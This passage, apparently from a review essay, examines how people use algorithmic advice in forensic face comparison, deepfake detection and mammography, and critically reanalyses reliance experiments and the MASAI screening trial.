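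In the third experiment, people saw the algorithm's answer either alone or with a percentage score for the faces' similarity. Adding the score raised accuracy by 1.1 points and made people more certain, but it helped only when the algorithm was right. The algorithm's wrong answers mostly had scores close to the cutoff between "match" and "mismatch", so an attentive user could have treated such scores as a warning. The participants, who had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, apparently didn't learn to do this.

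### Choosing from a list of faces

When police search for an unknown suspect, face recognition software returns a list of similar faces, as fingerprint software does with prints. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study by White and colleagues in which a commercial system searched millions of photographs and returned the eight most similar to each target. Participants picked the right face only 45% of the time when it was on the list, and rejected the whole list only 45% of the time when it wasn't. Passport officers who used such software at work made errors on more than half of the trials, as students did. In a study by Heyer and colleagues, both professionals and novices made more errors with longer lists.

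These results describe how people handle difficult lists, because better searches return candidates who look more alike. They don't show whether people followed the software's ranking. Stewart and Kukucka tested the influence of scores directly with 149 online volunteers, who compared a surveillance image with three candidates, none of whom was the person in the image. The researchers randomly assigned the faces scores of 98, 90 and 84, which supposedly came from face-recognition software. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked and then chose one or none.

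| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of the 110 identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how similar people thought the faces were, but not whom they identified. But with only 110 identifications, the top-scoring candidate's true share could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%, so a moderate effect is still possible. The candidate with a score of 98 always appeared first, so position may explain some of the difference in ratings.

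In a second task, the researchers randomly gave each candidate a short biography instead of a score. Candidates with a record of similar crimes received only slightly higher similarity ratings than those with military service (3.53 versus 3.14), but they received 51% of the identifications. The biographies therefore mainly affected identifications, whereas the scores in the first task had affected only the ratings. A study that recorded only one measure would have missed one of these effects. The two tasks used different faces, White men in the first and Black men in the second, so it isn't clear that the type of information caused the difference.

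The most worrying result is that 74% of participants in the first task identified an innocent man, and the scores had little to do with this. The experiment can't show how often a high score would help people find the right man, because he was never on the list.

### Choosing the reviewer

People differ greatly in how well they compare faces, so a laboratory might gain more from choosing reviewers carefully than from redesigning the display. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by Dobolyi and colleagues that gave nearly 4,000 people a standard face-recognition test and compared their judgements with those of six algorithms. People with higher scores agreed more with the algorithms. Agreement also sometimes differed between Black and white faces, in ways that varied by algorithm.

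Dobolyi sensibly argues that organisations should measure their reviewers' ability as they would an algorithm's. But agreement with the algorithm doesn't show that skilled reviewers catch more of its mistakes, because a reviewer who compares faces the way the algorithm does may share its errors. To find out whether skilled reviewers catch more, the researchers would have to show reviewers the algorithm's wrong answers and count how many they reject.

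In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people who were better at comparing faces without help did not gain significantly more or less from the system's advice. In the follow-up, however, the participants who equalled or beat the system had been more accurate than the rest before they saw any advice. Skill seems to affect final accuracy even if it doesn't make people better at using advice.

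### Hiding scores, shuffling lists and deciding first

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, and Stewart and Kukucka recommend the same for faces as the most cautious approach. No one has directly tested either proposal.

The closest evidence on scores comes from two further experiments by Dror and Wertheim, who made some scores artificially higher and others lower. The changes had no significant overall effect on how many matches examiners missed, though in one experiment examiners looked longer at candidates with higher scores. These results and the unchanged identifications in Stewart and Kukucka's study suggest that hiding scores would prevent few errors. It would probably also do little harm, unless examiners had learned to treat a borderline score as a warning.

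Shuffling could do more harm. In casework the true match, when the software finds it, is usually the top candidate, so examiners may be right to spend longer on that candidate. In one of their further experiments, Dror and Wertheim assigned candidates to ranks and scores at random on some lists. The odds of missing a match were about 1.5 times as high on those lists, but the same manipulation had no significant overall effect in the other experiment. The examiners didn't know that the ranks and scores were meaningless, so these results show the effect of a misleading ranking. Examiners who knew that a list was in random order might look at every candidate with equal care, or might tire before the end.

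Dror and Wertheim think it is unclear whether shuffling is justified. Researchers would first have to find out whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

More evidence supports deciding before seeing the advice, although most of it comes from other tasks. Kokje and colleagues cite studies in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. They report that early results in face comparison show no significant change in overall accuracy, but some change in how people rely on the AI and how confident they are. This resembles the experiments on judging defendants, where people who answered first were more accurate until they saw the wrong advice.

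In a search, the software supplies the candidates, so examiners can't decide before they see them. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding only the scores until the examiner has recorded a decision. The examiner could then change it, but would have to document the change. Even if accuracy stayed the same, a court could see what the examiner had concluded from the images alone.

Combining separate ratings, as Phillips and colleagues did, has the best evidence of improving accuracy, and that evidence comes from professional examiners. But the method applies to a single pair of faces, and like any fixed rule, it can override the examiner's judgment.

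Stewart and Kukucka also mention adding people to the list who can't be the culprit, such as someone who resembles the suspect but died before the crime. Identifying that person is certainly a mistake, so a laboratory could use such lists to estimate how many false identifications it makes in real cases. To compare the remedies, it could randomly assign these lists to ranked or shuffled order, with or without scores. It could also plant known matches in some of them, and record misses, false identifications and the time examiners take.

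## Results from deepfake detection and medical image reading

Someone judging a suspected deepfake often has only one image and a general idea of what real faces look like, whereas a face examiner has two photographs to compare. In *Too good to be true* (2026), Dunn, White and colleagues tested how well 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people could detect current AI-generated faces under these conditions. Homeland Security Newswire's *People Are Overconfident About Spotting AI Faces* reports that people of average ability did only slightly better than chance but were still confident. The super-recognisers scored 7% higher than the other participants, who were motivated and better than a typical sample.

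University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* describes a test of 664 people in which untrained participants of typical ability recognised 31% of the fakes and super-recognisers recognised 41%. Both groups did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, because they judged most of the fakes to be real. The hit rate alone can't show whether they tended to judge every face as real or found the fakes more convincing than the photographs.

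### Unaided judgements of video

People seem to do better with videos of public figures. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 young adults each watched four short clips, two real and two fake. They caught 72% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 21% of the real clips, which gives a d′ of 1.40 and a slight bias towards answering "real". Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.57 for real clips and 3.56 for fakes, although they were more often wrong about the fakes.

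Chen and Goh also report an expected calibration error of 0.32 for fakes and 0.24 for real clips. They calculated it separately for each participant, from two clips of each kind. With so few clips, even a perfectly calibrated person looks badly calibrated. Someone who is 75% sure of both answers, and right 75% of the time, would have an average error of 0.28. The difference between fakes and real clips may be genuine, but the values are poor evidence of overconfidence.

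Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, found clearer overconfidence. Their 110 participants correctly judged 63% of the clips from one older collection and 60% from another, and rated their confidence about 12 points above their accuracy. Detectors had scored between 87.5% and 97.5% on the clips from the first collection. But in *Is this real?*, people beat the detector on videos and did no better than chance on face images, which a different algorithm classified very accurately. Whether people or software are better at spotting fakes therefore depends on the medium, the clips and the detector.

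Hashmi and colleagues told participants the right answer after each clip and later showed them all the clips again. Accuracy on the first collection rose by only 4.7 points, while people reversed 27.6% of their answers, which means they changed about 16% from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong. People's answers on this task are evidently unstable even without a tool's advice.

### Guidance that was wrong half the time

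Pearson and colleagues did not record first answers in their experiment on 80 real and synthetic faces, where the supposed AI or human guidance was wrong half the time. The last column of this table shows what people would have done if the guidance had no effect:

| Average number of faces | "AI" guidance | "Human" guidance | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct guidance (of 40) | 30.5 | 30.2 | 26.8 to 28.4 |
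| Agreed with wrong guidance (of 40) | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.6 to 13.2 |
| Agreed in total (of 80) | 48.4 | 46.9 | 40 |

Each face appeared with correct guidance for some participants and wrong guidance for others. Someone who ignored the guidance would therefore agree with it on an average of 40 of the 80 faces, regardless of their skill at the task. With the "AI" guidance, average agreement was 48.4, a net shift of about eight answers toward the guidance. The number of changed answers could be higher, because some participants may have changed answers to disagree with the guidance.

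By the usual measure, the over-reliance rate is 45%, because people agreed with the guidance on an average of 17.9 of the 40 items where it was wrong. But they would have made the same mistake on about 30% of those items without any guidance.

Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with it more often when it was correct. However, people who ignore guidance also agree with it more often when it is correct, because they are right more often than wrong. With an unaided accuracy of 67%, they would agree with correct guidance on 13.6 more items than with wrong guidance. The observed differences were 12.6 for "AI" guidance and 13.5 for "human" guidance, so these counts provide no evidence of strategic use.

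The comparison with unaided people is also uncertain. Participants judged 66% of the faces correctly, and Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference from a baseline of 67% taken from an earlier study. But they had chosen faces that between 64% and 84% of earlier participants had judged correctly, and the average for such faces in their table is about 71%. Against that baseline, the guidance lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The right baseline may lie between 67% and 71%, because faces chosen for their high scores in one study tend to score a little lower in the next. A group judging the same 80 faces without guidance would have resolved this uncertainty.

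The experiment also does not establish that people treat AI and human guidance alike. The difference in total agreement was 1.5 faces, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 3.4. Since the "human" guidance changed only about seven answers, the "AI" guidance could have had the same influence or about 50% more.

### Stating a detector's false-alarm rate

*Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people adjust their reliance on a deepfake detector to what they know about it. The 390 participants judged 32 faces with each of two detectors, one described as having a false-alarm rate of 3% and the other 30%. Neither detector existed, and the labels were right for half of the faces in both rounds. Some participants (the "warned" group below) first read about harms from deepfakes, such as faked kidnappings.

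Zhou and colleagues report how often people agreed with each label. The last two columns can be calculated from their figures:

| Group | Stated false-alarm rate | Agreed with "synthetic" | Agreed with "real" | Answered "real" overall | Pull of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not warned | 3% | 59% | 67% | 54% | 26 points |
| Not warned | 30% | 53% | 74% | 60.5% | 27 points |
| Warned | 3% | 57% | 70% | 56.5% | 27 points |
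| Warned | 30% | 63% | 72% | 54.5% | 35 points |

The pull is how much more often people answered "real" after a "real" label than after a "synthetic" one. In the group without a warning, the higher false-alarm rate hardly changed the pull, but it made people answer "real" more often overall. Zhou and colleagues describe this as less "compliance" with one label and more "reliance" on the other, but a single shift toward answering "real" explains both changes.

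In the warned group, the labels had more influence when the stated false-alarm rate was 30%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who see a serious risk may prefer an overcautious detector. This explanation is doubtful because the warning didn't make people see a greater risk. At the end, the warned group rated the risk 4.78 out of 7, and the other group rated it 4.90.

Participants also had no way to work out how much a "real" label was worth, because nobody told them how many fakes each detector caught. With F for the false-alarm rate and H for the hit rate, the likelihood ratio in favour of a genuine image is:

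(1 − F) / (1 − H)

If both detectors catch 90% of fakes, the one with the 3% false-alarm rate is 9.7 times as likely to label a real item "real" as a fake one, and the other is 7 times as likely. If the first detector catches only 50% of fakes, its ratio falls to 1.9. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people who put more faith in "real" labels from the detector with more false alarms may have assumed that it also missed fewer fakes. A laboratory that tells examiners about a tool's errors should therefore give both its false-alarm rate and its miss rate.

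Trust was slightly higher for the detector with the lower rate (3.75 against 3.62 out of 7), but it didn't predict whether people followed the labels. In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), a computational model of another deepfake experiment suggested that trust did influence people's willingness to agree. A single questionnaire after 32 faces might miss changes in trust from one face to the next.

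### A real detector and the information people left unused

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds*, used a real detector and videos in two online studies with 15,016 participants. People and the detector were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the detector's prediction did better than people or the detector alone, which is called complementary performance, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate. *Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) describes how the 304 paid participants classified a video, saw the detector's label and could then change their answer. It notes that this part of the study had no untreated group, so some of the improvement could have come from answering a second time.

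Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, later asked how much information the final answers in these data had left unused. Their measure again relies on an ideal judge. The judge sees some signal V, such as the detector's answer, knows how often each possible answer goes with a fake, and states the best probability. R(V) is the judge's expected score, and R(∅) is the score with no signal at all:

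information value of V = R(V) − R(∅)

value that V adds to decisions D = R(D and V) − R(D)

For deepfakes, the score is one minus the squared error used in the Brier score. The 200 images from the earlier example show how this works, assuming that half of the images in every group are fake:

| What the ideal judge sees | Expected score | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.750 | 0 |
| Examiner's first answer | 0.790 | 0.040 |
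| Detector's answer | 0.840 | 0.090 |
| Both of these answers | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| Final answer with display A | 0.826 | 0.076 |
| Final answer with display B | 0.837 | 0.087 |

The detector's answer adds 0.060 to the value of the examiner's first answer, while the examiner's first answer adds only 0.010 to the value of the detector's. The assessor then measures how much of the detector's information the final answers left unused by giving the judge the detector's answer alongside them. This raises the value by 0.027 with display A and by 0.007 with display B, so examiners using display A left more of the detector's information unused.

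Guo and colleagues estimate that the AI's predictions in Groh's data contained about 65% of the available information. People's decisions contained about 15% without seeing the predictions and about 30% after seeing them.

This result is compatible with Groh and colleagues' finding that people with the detector did better than the detector alone, although the two seem to conflict. The ideal judge corrects any consistent distortion in the detector's scores. If a detector scored every genuine video at 0.6 and every fake at 0.9, it would call them all fake at a cutoff of 0.5, but the ideal judge could still use the scores to tell them apart perfectly. Part of the AI's 65% may be information that people couldn't use until someone recalibrated the scores. Guo and colleagues also used a different scoring rule. They describe the data as coming from 5,524 people recruited on Prolific, but only 304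 of Groh's participants reportedly came from that platform, so it isn't clear whose decisions they analysed.

Like the losses in the earlier framework, the percentages depend on what counts as available information. Here, that information was the AI's predictions, the human decisions and seven features that Groh's team had labelled by hand, such as blur and flickering faces. The individual features are more useful than the percentages for designing training. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's decisions more than the AI's, so viewers might benefit from learning to look for flicker.

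In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure can be used to predict which tool will help people more. They had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features that people couldn't interpret. According to the measure, this model could add more than twice as much as the other to people's own estimates. People's average error fell by 6.24 percentage points with this model and 5.96 with the other. The prediction of which model would help more was correct, but most of the predicted advantage disappeared when people used the models.

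Guo and colleagues also compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with five image models, using blood tests for heart problems as ground truth. Each model provided information about the test results that the reports lacked, and vice versa. The radiologists had not written their reports to predict blood tests, so this doesn't show that they overlooked what the models found.

### Wrong suggestions in mammography

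For evidence of how radiologists respond to advice, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 of them mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI. After ten mammograms with correct suggestions came 40 more, of which 12 had wrong ones. The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

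| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups looked equally good when the suggestions were correct, but the wrong suggestions showed how much less the beginners were contributing. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade than the other 28, part of the drop in accuracy would have occurred without advice. Measuring how much would require unaided readings of the same images.

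AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on another experiment, which recorded where readers looked. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The wrong suggestion apparently cut their search short, which is the omission error known from cockpit research.

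Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that years of experience, specialisation and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who benefited from the tool overall. Radiologists who did worse on their own did not consistently gain more. This is compatible with the mammography results, because experienced radiologists may resist more wrong suggestions than beginners but also reject more right ones, or have fewer mistakes for the AI to correct.

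### Clinicians who kept their first answer

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six experiments involving more than 300 clinicians, including the MRI, ECG, X-ray and endoscopy data that Campagner and colleagues used for their influence measures. When the AI contradicted a clinician's first answer, the clinician switched only 28% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues call giving up a right answer for wrong advice "misuse" and rejecting a correction "disuse".

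Disuse was a bigger problem than misuse. The pooled odds ratio for misuse was about 0.2, so clinicians usually resisted wrong advice when their first answer was right. For disuse it was about 2, meaning they rejected corrections more often than they accepted them. The paper's text and table give somewhat different pooled values, but both support the same conclusion. The X-ray readers were an exception and accepted most corrections.

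Accuracy still rose by 3.5 percentage points on average (95% interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the abstract gives the gain as two points. The X-ray readers achieved complementary performance, gaining 9.4 points with an AI less accurate than they were, but this result comes from seven people and 12 images.

The paper's main measure is less convincing. Appropriate reliance averaged 0.28, which Cabitza and colleagues classify as "poor". But the AI contradicted only 27% of first answers. When it agreed, the score, like Campagner and colleagues' version, gives credit only if the clinician's confidence changed in the right direction. A clinician who handled every disagreement perfectly, but whose confidence stayed the same when the AI agreed, would score 0.27, which is also "poor".

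Missing confidence ratings could lower the score further. The ECG readers scored 0.17, or "insufficient", although Campagner and colleagues had given the same study 0.52. Cabitza and colleagues report confidence for only five of the six experiments. If the ECG study is the one without ratings, none of its readers' agreements with the AI could count, and the low score would reflect the missing ratings rather than how readers used the advice.

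### Why a trial can favour a tool that people use imperfectly

An outcome trial randomly assigns patients to care with or without the tool and compares what happens to them. It doesn't need to record whether anyone followed the advice. The fall from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking experiment sounds disastrous, but its effect on patients depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Suppose the AI misses 100 cancers in 1,000, that these are no harder for readers than the rest, and that correct prompts raise the readers' detection rate from 71% to an invented 78%:

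| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 900 | 639 | 702 |
| AI misses the cancer | 100 | 71 | 39 |
| Total | 1,000 | 710 | 741 |

Automation bias makes readers miss 32 cancers here, but the AI helps them find 63 others, so a trial would show a net gain of 31 and support using the AI. It would not show that readers would have found 32 more, for a total of 773, if they had ignored the AI's misses.

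The result also depends on the tool's error rate. To make up for the harm, correct prompts have to raise detection by 3.6 points with 100 misses and by almost 14 with 300. A trial of one version of a tool may therefore be a poor guide to a version with a different threshold. A trial also has to count false alarms, since fewer than one woman in a hundred at a typical screening has breast cancer. If the AI led radiologists to recall one more healthy woman in a hundred, they would recall about 1,000 more women for every 100,000 screened.

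The largest test of this kind is MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first scored the mammograms, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists. In 2025 the researchers reported that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists. False alarms were about equally common in the two groups.

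Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and include some that the screening missed. In January 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's aim of showing that screening with AI is no worse. The difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

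The MASAI trial is much better evidence for adopting the procedure than any reliance score would be. However, it tested the software, the sorting of mammograms and the radiologists' use of the scores together. The workload fell because of the sorting, which would reduce the number of readings even if the radiologists ignored every score. The trial can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed because the software had scored a mammogram as low risk. An experiment with planted errors can measure that, and may suggest a display that would improve the procedure.

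A forensic laboratory rarely learns the truth about its cases, so its closest equivalent to such a trial would be planted cases.

### Comparing the two fields

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in both Groh's deepfake experiments and the mammography experiments. People in both fields also made limited use of good advice. Clinicians kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, and viewers who saw a deepfake detector's predictions gave answers that contained less than half the information in those predictions.

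The choice of measure partly determines which problem looks worse. Pearson and colleagues' participants accepted 45% of the wrong guidance, but it changed only about eight of their 80 answers. Cabitza and colleagues' clinicians scored "poor" on appropriate reliance even though they became more accurate.

The results also depend on how many items are fake and how often the advice is wrong. In most of the deepfake experiments half of the items were fake, and in two of them half of the advice was wrong. When half the items are fake, a bias towards answering "real" makes people miss more fakes but reduces false alarms by a similar number. If one clip in a hundred were fake, the same bias would reduce the total number of errors but still let more fakes through. Advice that is wrong half the time is useless, so its influence can only be neutral or harmful, and experiments that use it can't show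 how much people would gain from a good detector.

Expertise is the hardest difference to judge, because the deepfake participants were lay people and the medical participants were clinicians. The clinicians' reluctance to switch could come from their training, their confidence or the tasks. Forensic examiners, like the clinicians, are trained for the job, but they seldom get the kind of feedback that a radiologist gets from a biopsy.
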